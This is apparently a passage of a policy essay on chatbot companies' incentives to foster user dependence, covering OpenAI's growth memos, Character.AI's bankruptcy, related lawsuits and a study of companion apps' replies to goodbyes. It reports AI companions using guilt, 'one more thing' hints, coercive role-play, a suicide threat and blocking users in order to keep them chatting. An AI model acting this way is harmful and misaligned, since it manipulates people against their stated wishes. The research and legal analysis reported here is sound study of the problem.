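### Growth targets after the rollback

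In October 2025, two months after some users complained that the new, safer GPT-5 was cold, Turley declared a "Code Orange", an internal alarm. He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange that spring, over the sycophancy problem.

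OpenAI's usual answer is that return visits show ChatGPT is useful, as its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times. This is a reasonable defence of measuring return visits, because a chatbot that nobody used twice would probably be a bad one.

A company can also meet a target for daily users without making anyone more dependent. Suppose ChatGPT's weekly users open it on four days a week on average. To get 5% more daily users, OpenAI could attract 5% more people with the same habits, or get its existing users to open it on 4.2 days a week. New users might arrive because the product had become faster or could do more. But in his message, Turley partly blamed the chatbot's failure to connect with people, so the way it talked to them was an obvious thing to change.

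Altman announced in October that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. In December, as Google gained ground, he declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o said the method had earlier produced a "wow" bump in daily users.

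This sequence is some of the best evidence for the claim about incentives. Altman treated the severe cases as the obstacle to a warmer chatbot and to training that had increased use. Once the company believed it had dealt with those cases, it went back to both. If mild dependence had mattered as much in these decisions, OpenAI would also have needed to know how much of the earlier increase in use came from people who were glad to return and how much came from people who were not.

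We should be careful about inferring too much from the memos, because they don't show how OpenAI trained its later models. The company says it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not count too heavily. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that it balances feedback with expert review and testing, to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. That may be possible, since a chatbot can be kind to someone while telling them their plan is bad.

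OpenAI also announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, over the objections of some of its most attached users. By then, Fortune (2026) reported, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model every day, so the company had little to lose.

### What OpenAI says it optimises in 2026

When OpenAI introduced advertising in 2026, it published the principle "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and said it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. According to the marketing magazine Communicate, the executives responsible for ChatGPT's revenue rank user trust first, then value to users, value to advertisers and finally revenue. The magazine also cites former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig's warning about commercial incentives as a reason to doubt that such principles will last.

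OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent rules out one goal that worries critics, and it costs the company little because long sessions are expensive to serve. The company can still optimise for return visits. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, says a cynic would take the promise to mean that OpenAI will optimise first for retention, then for turning users into paying customers.

OpenAI has continued to measure its success by growth. Early in 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, The Decoder reported. The company had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with subscribers who cancelled, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

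OpenAI could keep its promise about time and still meet its growth targets if the office worker opened the chatbot every night for ten minutes instead of an hour. The worker would get back fifty minutes a night, which is a real improvement even if the remaining ten were still unwanted.

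## How companion apps keep users from leaving

A companion app sells a relationship, so it has little else to offer users who stop chatting. If the company weakens their attachment, they will think the product has become worse. OpenAI, by contrast, could get an office worker to chat much less in the evening and still keep the subscription, because its chatbot is also useful at work.

### How companion apps charge for attachment

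We know more about Character.AI's finances than its rivals' because its chief executive described them under oath after the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about two hours a day on it. In August 2026 the app brought in $5.3 million, of which $2.8 million came from subscriptions and $2.5 million from adverts.

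A subscription cost $9.99 a month in 2025 and added features such as voice calls with characters, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. If every subscriber still paid that price, the August figure implies about 280,000 subscribers, or one in 43 monthly users. Adverts were earning about $2.50 a year for each monthly user. OpenAI earns about the same from adverts for each weekly user who doesn't subscribe, although ChatGPT's free users presumably spend far less than two hours a day on it. Long conversations alone don't seem to be worth much to advertisers.

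Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* puts revenue at the companion app Chai at about $40 million a year from more than 10 million users, or less than $4 per user. Chai keeps its costs down partly by using smaller models. Replika has far fewer users than Character.AI but relies more on subscriptions and earns more per user.

Apps can also sell intimacy through small purchases. Replika has charged for romantic role-play, and Character.AI introduced in-app purchases in early 2026. Some apps give people a limited number of free messages a day and charge for more, so they can profit from longer conversations.

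### What the apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion app before leaving, which gives the app a last chance to keep them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

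The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion before the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", although no real user wrote them.

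The share of replies that were manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, which would lower it to 31%.

| Tactic | What a reply might do | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Complain that the user is leaving already | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Plead that the companion needs the user | 21% |
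| Pressure to respond | Demand an answer before the user goes | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hint at something the user has yet to hear | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Act out grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carry on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

Flourish's result fits the claim about incentives, since the company behind it is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. But Flourish is only one app, and the other five don't show a simple link between revenue and manipulation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts, yet of the five, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation and Chai had the lowest. Chai's rate was the lowest even though the company had published experiments in training its chatbots to keep people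 talking.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether companies instructed the models to use these tactics or the models learned them in training. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Some users may enjoy a jealous or clingy character, as they might in a novel, so not every such reply is manipulative.

### What the replies do to people

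To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes, and did not know they would receive extra pay for staying.

In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye to an imaginary companion app and the app's reply. They rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app or criticise it to others, and whether the company should be liable for any harm. The table shows the average results of both experiments, with the ratings from 0 to 100.

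| Reply | Messages after goodbye | Seconds after goodbye | Would quit | Would criticise | Company liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 | 61 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 | 66 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 | 76 |

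All five tactics kept people talking longer. The most effective was the hint, in which Jessie said there was "one more thing" to say before the user went. The paper reports that manipulative replies raised the number of messages sent after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though the averages in its table imply a ratio of nearly 16. The ratio is so large because people who received a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 82 seconds.

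Some of this engagement was people trying again to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to go. About 43% replied politely, and some people reassured Jessie or offered to talk later. A question or a plea also invites an answer, unlike "take care."

Participants also reported how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. For every tactic, angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not spend more time chatting, which suggests short, annoyed answers. One person asked, "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained why people stayed. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence about the replies themselves, because participants rated their feelings only after they finished chatting.

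A further experiment with 1,160 people supports the finding about enjoyment. It compared the hint with a neutral farewell after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation, and the hint worked equally well after both. The hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and made people want to continue, but they expected no more enjoyment from doing so. This resembles the split between wanting and liking that Kirk and colleagues found over a month. Talking for another minute and a half out of curiosity is not dependence, though, and none of these experiments tested whether the tactics brought anyone back the next day.

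Coercive and needy replies made people more inclined to quit, criticise the app, hold the company liable and say it deserved to be sued. The average rating for whether the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 after a neutral reply to 37 after a coercive one. Replies that pressured users to respond raised only the intentions to quit and criticise, and replies that complained about an early exit raised only perceived liability. The hint had no significant effect on any of these measures.

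A company that cared only about retention and its reputation would therefore stop its app from pleading with users to stay, but still let it hint that it had "one more thing" to say. That fits the claim that companies have stronger reasons to remove obvious harms than subtle ones. But participants saw only a single reply, from an app they didn't use. A regular user who had seen the same hint every night for a month might find it much more irritating.

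The audit also suggests that companies had not optimised these replies very carefully. Hints made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while the needy and coercive replies that most repelled people made up about a third. Companies could have removed the worst replies at little cost, so their failure to do so looks more like neglect than a plan to trap users, though users get the same replies either way.

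### Companions that resist a breakup

A laboratory conversation with Jessie cannot show what happens in a relationship that lasts for months. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. Ten were still in the relationship and six had ended it. Thirteen of the 16 also shared excerpts from their chats.

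The companions ended nearly every reply with a question, and many asked for reassurance or pushed for more commitment. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her choice. Another participant tried to leave the Kindroid app but went back because his companions seemed so lifelike. When a third tried to break up with a companion on Character.AI, it threatened suicide, which frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. The threat may have come from the role the companion was playing, because another user had based it on someone in a book who had a mental illness.

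Six of the 16 people had formed their relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. One told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he found himself asking what was worrying it.

The clearest link to revenue came from a woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her whenever they argued. She had to win him back, but the app limited her free messages each day. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and after that she had to pay. The company earned more when these arguments happened, so it had a financial reason not to look into them, though this one account doesn't show that it designed them to sell messages.

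Chen and Hiniker call such features *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to serve the product at the user's expense. Their study cannot show how common these patterns are, because they recruited people through online forums, approached others who had posted publicly about their companions, and let participants choose which chats to share. Some participants also thought their companion was worth the money. An autistic man said that talking to his about family problems helped his mental health, and that he was happy to pay $40 for it.

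### When Replika changed its companions

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. De Freitas and colleagues recount that users reported reactions resembling grief. The companions kept their names and faces, but many users felt that someone they knew had become a different person. The following month, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

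A Replika user who leaves loses a particular companion that no competitor can supply, whereas someone who switches music services can still hear the same songs. Attachment therefore protects the company from competition, and it makes leaving painful even for people who would prefer to spend less time on the app.

Users' attachment also makes the product difficult to fix. If a company made its companions less clingy overnight, the most attached users, whom the change should help, might suffer most. That is a good reason to make changes gradually and warn users first, but a company can also use it as an excuse to change nothing. Replika's reversal doesn't show whether the company cared more about comforting distressed users or keeping them as customers, because restoring the feature did both. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o is ambiguous in the same way.

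### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023 (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Its founders left for Google the next year in a $2.7 billion deal (Shopifreaks, 2025, *Character.AI Weighs Sale or $1B Funding Amid Rising Costs*). The company had about 20 million monthly users in early 2025. That summer it began showing ads and considered selling itself or raising money at a valuation above $1 billion. From October 2025 it restricted open-ended chats for users under 18 and eventually ended them.

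Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for auction. A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition opened the bidding for the app at $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that a judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bid. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale because the company's records included children's conversations.

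Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's auction with a bid of more than $32 million, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Together the two bids come to about 5% of Character.AI's 2023 valuation. Character.AI says the app will keep running and under-18s' accounts will not pass to the buyer. Both deals still needed court approval in early December, with a hearing due on the 7th and 8th.

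### Legal exposure or weak revenue

Families sued Character.AI over the deaths and self-harm of teenagers, and the company settled several of the cases early in 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed its financial problems on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A company in bankruptcy has some reason to emphasise outside pressures over its own business decisions, but he also told the court that Character.AI had struggled with profitability "at all times".

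The accounts support that admission. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from his declaration, and we can turn them into monthly amounts:

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Revenue, August 2026 | $5.3 million |
| Computing, average for January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, average for January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
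| Operating loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Computing and salaries together cost Character.AI about $4.2 million a month more than it earned, even in its best month for revenue. These figures imply that all other costs, including lawyers and marketing, came to between $4 million and $5 million. Even without legal fees, the company would have lost at least $4 million a month.

The company halved its computing costs, which had been $13.8 million a month in 2024, by using cheaper chips and adapting freely available models. Its revenue roughly doubled between July 2025 and August 2026, even though it lost its under-18 users during that time. Revenue might have grown faster if they had stayed.

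Many AI companies lose money for years and survive because investors keep funding them. OpenAI loses far more than Character.AI ever did. Character.AI needed outside money because its revenue was weak, so lawsuits could have ruined it by scaring investors away, even if they weren't its largest cost. Rijo reports that the lawsuits did scare investors away. But investors had other reasons not to fund the company, since its founders had left and it no longer built its own models. Legal exposure may explain why nobody funded it, but the published figures can't show whether investors would have done so if no family had sued.

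Other companies could draw different lessons from the bankruptcy. A company that blames the lawsuits will work harder to prevent severe incidents, while one that blames low revenue will look for ways to earn more from each attached user or serve them more cheaply. Unless its costs are much lower, Smirks and Pangs has bought an app that loses money on people who use it for two hours a day, so it will have to raise revenue from those users or cut the cost of serving them.

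## Why lawsuits and publicity bear mostly on severe incidents

The families who sued Character.AI could ask a court for compensation for a death or an injury. An office worker who has lost a year of evenings to a chatbot has much less harm to show a judge, and probably no story that would interest a newspaper. Lawsuits and publicity therefore give the company less financial reason to prevent this milder harm.

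### What a harm costs the company

Suppose a company cares only about profit. The expected cost of a type of harm over a year is:

number of cases × chance that a case leads to payment × average payment + lost reputation

Lost reputation means the money a company loses when bad news drives away customers, investors or staff. The company will act if the cost it avoids exceeds the expense of acting plus any lost revenue.

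The table applies this to two remedies, using invented numbers. One is a system that detects users in crisis and directs them to help. The other is a redesign that makes the chatbot easier to leave.

| | Severe incidents | Mild dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 100 | 10 million |
| Chance that a case leads to payment | 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| Average payment, including legal fees | $5 million | $500 |
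| Expected payments | $50 million | $5,000 |
| Lost reputation | $100 million | $2 million |
| Total expected cost | $150 million | About $2 million |
| Cost avoided if the remedy prevents half the cases | $75 million | About $1 million |
| Expense of the remedy | $20 million | $1 million |
| Revenue lost | $5 million | $50 million |
| Effect on profit | +$50 million | −$50 million |

The company installs crisis detection but rejects the redesign. Yet if each dependent user would pay $200 a year to be free of the habit, mild dependence does $2 billion of harm, and the redesign would remove half of that harm for $51 million.

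The difference is mostly due to the chance that the company will have to pay. If one in 50 dependent users recovered $500, expected payments would rise to $100 million and the company would break even on the redesign.

The redesign might also prevent severe incidents. If it were the company's only way to prevent them and it prevented half, it would add about $25 million to profit, and ordinary users would benefit from the company's fear of lawsuits. But crisis detection would add $50 million, so the company would choose that first. The redesign would then prevent too few of the remaining incidents to pay for itself.

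Real companies can only guess at these figures, and their managers care about more than profit. A start-up with little money may also ignore the risk of a judgment it could never pay.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

To win compensation for an injury in an American court, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that its product or conduct was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. The court then decides how much money to award for the harm. The details vary by state and type of claim.

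*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the fullest guide to how these steps apply to chatbots. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He grew attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so Conway decided which claims could succeed if Garcia proved her facts, and made no finding about what caused the death.

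Conway accepted that Character.AI had a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. The office worker could use some of this reasoning, since Altman has written publicly about people who want to use ChatGPT less and feel they cannot. But courts are more reluctant to impose a duty to prevent wasted time or disappointment than one to prevent physical injury.

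Proving a defect would be harder. Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims arose from its design, not from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The office worker would have to show that a friendly manner or a question at the end of a reply is a defect, even though many users like both.

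A court might well see such features as signs of a good product. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, cites an Illinois case in which the judge thought "addictive" was just another way of saying that the game platform Roblox's features were engaging. That argument is much easier to make about an adult who stays up too late than about a child who has died.

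The office worker might have spent the same evenings watching television, which makes it harder to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. A claim that the company failed to warn users would also be difficult. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, such a claim fails if the plaintiff already knew the risks, because a warning would have changed nothing. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers, whereas the office worker already knows how much time the chatbot takes up and keeps resolving to stop.

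Many claims would also fail because the law does not compensate the loss. Injury law mainly covers physical harm, diagnosed psychiatric illness and resulting costs such as medical bills and lost wages. It is much harder to recover damages for unhappiness. Even Garcia lost her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because there was no offensive physical contact and because the conduct was directed at her son when she was not present.

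If the office worker got through all these steps, the damages might be a $240 refund for a year's subscription. In the petition published with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for families suing OpenAI estimated that preparing eight cases for trial would require interviewing at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath. A lawyer who works for a share of the damages could justify that effort for a death, but not for a $240 refund.

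One of Garcia's surviving claims does not depend on how severely her son was harmed. She argued that Character.AI had been *unjustly enriched*, meaning it had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense, because it received his subscription fees and used his data to hold his attention. A company profits from mild dependence in much the same way. But because her son was a minor, Garcia could reject any contract he had made, whereas an adult subscriber has usually agreed to the terms and received the service. Goldman objects that almost every business uses customers' data to encourage repeat business, so the theory would make ordinary commerce unlawful.

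### What has happened in the family lawsuits

Conway's decision never led to a trial. Garcia and the companies told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and the companies had also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Garcia formally dropped her case on 15 October, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The settlement's terms are not on the public docket.

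In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents became the first to sue OpenAI over a death. Their son had started using ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. Fortune (2025) reported that he mentioned suicide 213 times in their conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm.

Those counts are useful to a plaintiff because they suggest that OpenAI had the information it needed to step in. The office worker's chat history would probably contain no such flags.

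In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate Raine's case with 11 others against OpenAI. Lawyers had described eight of the 12 in their petition. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and three concern adults who say ChatGPT caused their delusions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) rightly cautions that such petitions are partisan.

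The plaintiffs do complain about dependence. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster it through five features:

- a memory that stores intimate details
- a manner that imitates human empathy
- flattery
- persistent attempts to continue the conversation
- constant availability, which lets it take the place of other people

Ordinary users encounter all of these too. If a court found one of them defective and OpenAI removed it for everyone, the office worker could benefit from a bereaved family's lawsuit. But all eight plaintiffs allege that dependence led to a death or serious harm to health, and their lawyers would probably not have taken the cases over dependence alone.

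The number of cases is growing quickly. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen by July 2026 and that lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could last for years. In August the court was still approving the team of lawyers who will lead it, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026).

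The newest cases also involve severe harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that helps bring many of these lawsuits, announced three more in October. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the other two concern adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The group alleges that ChatGPT exploited users' vulnerabilities to make them dependent, and that this led to delusions, injury and death.

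Each lawsuit also makes similar ones cheaper to bring. The lawyers who prepared the first case against OpenAI relied heavily on what they had learned from suing Character.AI, and by November 2025 they were investigating dozens of other potential claims. Early cases therefore raise the chance, in the formula, that later severe incidents will lead to payment. This has not happened with mild dependence, because nobody has brought a successful first case.

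Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, checked court dockets up to 25 October 2026 and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Companies have paid settlements, however, so the threat of a lawsuit can change their behaviour without a verdict. But a private settlement may leave the product unchanged, and it gives other companies no ruling on which designs are unlawful.

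### How companies defend themselves

In its answer to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused their son's death. The company says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help from crisis services or people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Counting messages cannot settle the dispute, because one harmful reply at the wrong moment might matter more than many helpful ones, and someone already determined to die might have done so without a chatbot.

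OpenAI also argues that users bear responsibility for how they use ChatGPT. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes its claim that any harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. OpenAI noted that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. It cannot accuse the office worker of misuse, since the office worker uses the chatbot as intended. But it could argue that an adult who chooses to talk to a chatbot every night is responsible for that choice, and many jurors would probably agree.

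When a user harms someone else, OpenAI can argue that it did not know what the user intended. A woman has sued the company in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

What a company knew can also matter in a dependence case. In another federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a wrongful-death lawsuit while the California cases proceed. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. By the same logic, proof that OpenAI knew about suicide risk would not prove that it knew about everyday overuse. A company that measures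 mild dependence creates proof that it knew about the problem, so its lawyers may have reason to discourage the research.

Free speech may be the broadest defence. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, partly because its users have a right to receive what chatbots write. AEI, a conservative think tank, says extensive precedent supports the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed similar claims against media companies, including claims over a child's suicide.

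Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because it was unclear whether a language model's words express anyone's ideas. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Goldman thinks she was plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He also rejects her distinction between an app's design and its ideas, arguing that nobody can discuss one without the other.

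The settlement left these questions open. If higher courts keep Conway's distinction, it will help plaintiffs more when they sue over something that is clearly part of the design, such as a missing age check. A company could more plausibly call a warm tone or a tempting last question protected expression, because it consists entirely of words. The speech defence may therefore be strongest against lawsuits over the features that matter most for mild dependence.

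JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues against *strict liability*, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. McGinnis says strict liability is attractive because it compensates "visible harm", but that it could discourage AI systems whose larger benefits go unseen. If he is right, courts that respond only to visible harm will tend to overlook both a chatbot's diffuse benefits and its diffuse harms.

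### Class actions and consumer protection

A class action lets many people with small claims sue together. No one would hire a lawyer to recover $10, but paying that amount to each of the 10 million dependent users in the table would cost the company $100 million, just enough to make the redesign worthwhile.

Users can bring a class action only if their claims have enough in common. A court would have to decide whether each person was dependent, whether they wanted to stop, and whether the chatbot was the reason they didn't. Lawyers could avoid these questions by arguing that every subscriber overpaid because the company hid how habit-forming its product was, but they would need evidence that it hid this and that subscribers would otherwise have paid less. A company's terms may also require customers to settle disputes individually in private arbitration.

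Ordinary users have started to bring class actions against OpenAI, but these concern privacy rather than dependence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users allege that outside contractors review millions of chats and that the company misled people about how private they are. In October 2026 a mother and her two children proposed another class action over the collection of children's data. Users are easier to treat as a group in privacy cases because a company's privacy practices affect them in much the same way, whereas dependence varies from person to person.

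State attorneys general can avoid much of this difficulty. Consumer-protection laws usually let them seek penalties and court orders over deceptive practices without proving how much each customer lost. A private plaintiff often has to show more. Garcia, for example, had to allege "actual damages" to her son when she sued under Florida's consumer law.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. The state wants to hold the company's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable, and the penalties could run into billions of dollars (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

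On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more lawsuits against OpenAI, coordinating their work and sharing the same lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Most of the states' examples are severe, such as encouraging suicide or delusions and giving dangerous medical advice.

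But the states also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. They also mention damage to critical thinking, which someone can suffer without having a crisis. Many of their arguments resemble those the states used against Meta, which settled with them in August. These allegations are some of the best evidence against the view that the law can address only severe harm.

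Moen found that no court had ruled on any of the state lawsuits by 25 October. Even if the states win, they may do so by proving that OpenAI misled parents about the risk of suicide, and then the judge might never need to decide whether making users dependent is unlawful.

The states could have a more direct way to sue if a company broke its own promises. OpenAI has said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If internal records showed that it did, a state could accuse it of deceiving customers without having to find anyone who suffered a breakdown. No court has found that OpenAI broke this promise. The risk of such a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to make fewer promises or word them narrowly.

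In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm. The commission issued the orders for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the commission sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

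In its 2025 study, the commission came closer to addressing mild dependence by asking about engagement, though mainly with young users in mind. It could go further under its power to stop unfair practices. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can count as a substantial injury, and mild dependence causes this kind of harm. But the commission must also show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm and that the product's benefits do not outweigh it. A company would point out that anyone can close the app. The commission could respond with the company's internal tests, if they showed that people kept returning against their stated wishes.

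### Which cases reach the news

The formula's last term is lost reputation, which depends heavily on what journalists report. A lawsuit over a death gives them a named person, a specific accusation and chat records to quote. CBS News' June 2026 report *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* is about a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. A reporter writing about the office worker would have no court filing to quote or event to report, and might struggle to explain why the story should run this week.

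Journalists have good reasons to cover deaths, and their coverage may save lives. But readers can't judge from dramatic cases how common each kind of harm is. Even if journalists reported fifty crises and no evenings lost to chatbots, users could still be losing millions of evenings.

Publicity about a death can still draw attention to features that affect all users. In her US Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) described what happened to her son and also criticised the design of chatbots, including "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Adults who talk to a chatbot every night use the same kind of memory.

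Harms that aren't severe can also attract attention, as when people mocked OpenAI's April 2025 update for making ChatGPT too flattering. But dependence produces nothing as easy to share as an absurd reply, and people may be embarrassed to admit to it.

Publicity can even discourage a company from reducing attachment. Journalists reported the grief of users who missed GPT-4o, but users who found it easier to stop using GPT-5 at night had little reason to contact a journalist. A company that followed the coverage would have learned that making its chatbot less engaging brings complaints, but very little about the people it helped.

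## Which harms chatbot companies have reduced and which they have left

If lawsuits and publicity drive companies' safety work, most of their changes should follow a scandal, address a severe harm and reduce use only slightly. The table lists notable changes by five companies. Companies seldom say what prompted a change or how much it reduced use, so the columns for those two things rely partly on judgement.

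| Date | Company | Change | Likely trigger | Likely cost in use | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic | Develops a test for sycophancy | Its own research | None by itself | Yes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Withdraws a flattering update | Public mockery | Some, since testers had returned more often | An account of the causes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Adds break reminders | Reports of severe effects | Small | No |
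| August 2025 | OpenAI | Makes the less flattering GPT-5 the default | A planned upgrade, plus reports of delusions | Possibly large | In part |
| August 2025 | Meta | Stops its chatbots discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers | A Reuters investigation | Small | No |
| September 2025 | Google | Adds large-scale manipulation to the dangerous abilities it tests for | Its own research | None by itself | Yes |
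| September 2025 | OpenAI | Adds parental controls and sends sensitive chats to models that reason before replying | The Raine lawsuit | Small | No |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Retrains GPT-5 on psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance | Its own research, the April update and users' reports | Unknown | Yes |
| October 2025 | Character.AI | Limits, then ends, open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits and regulators | Large among teenagers | No |
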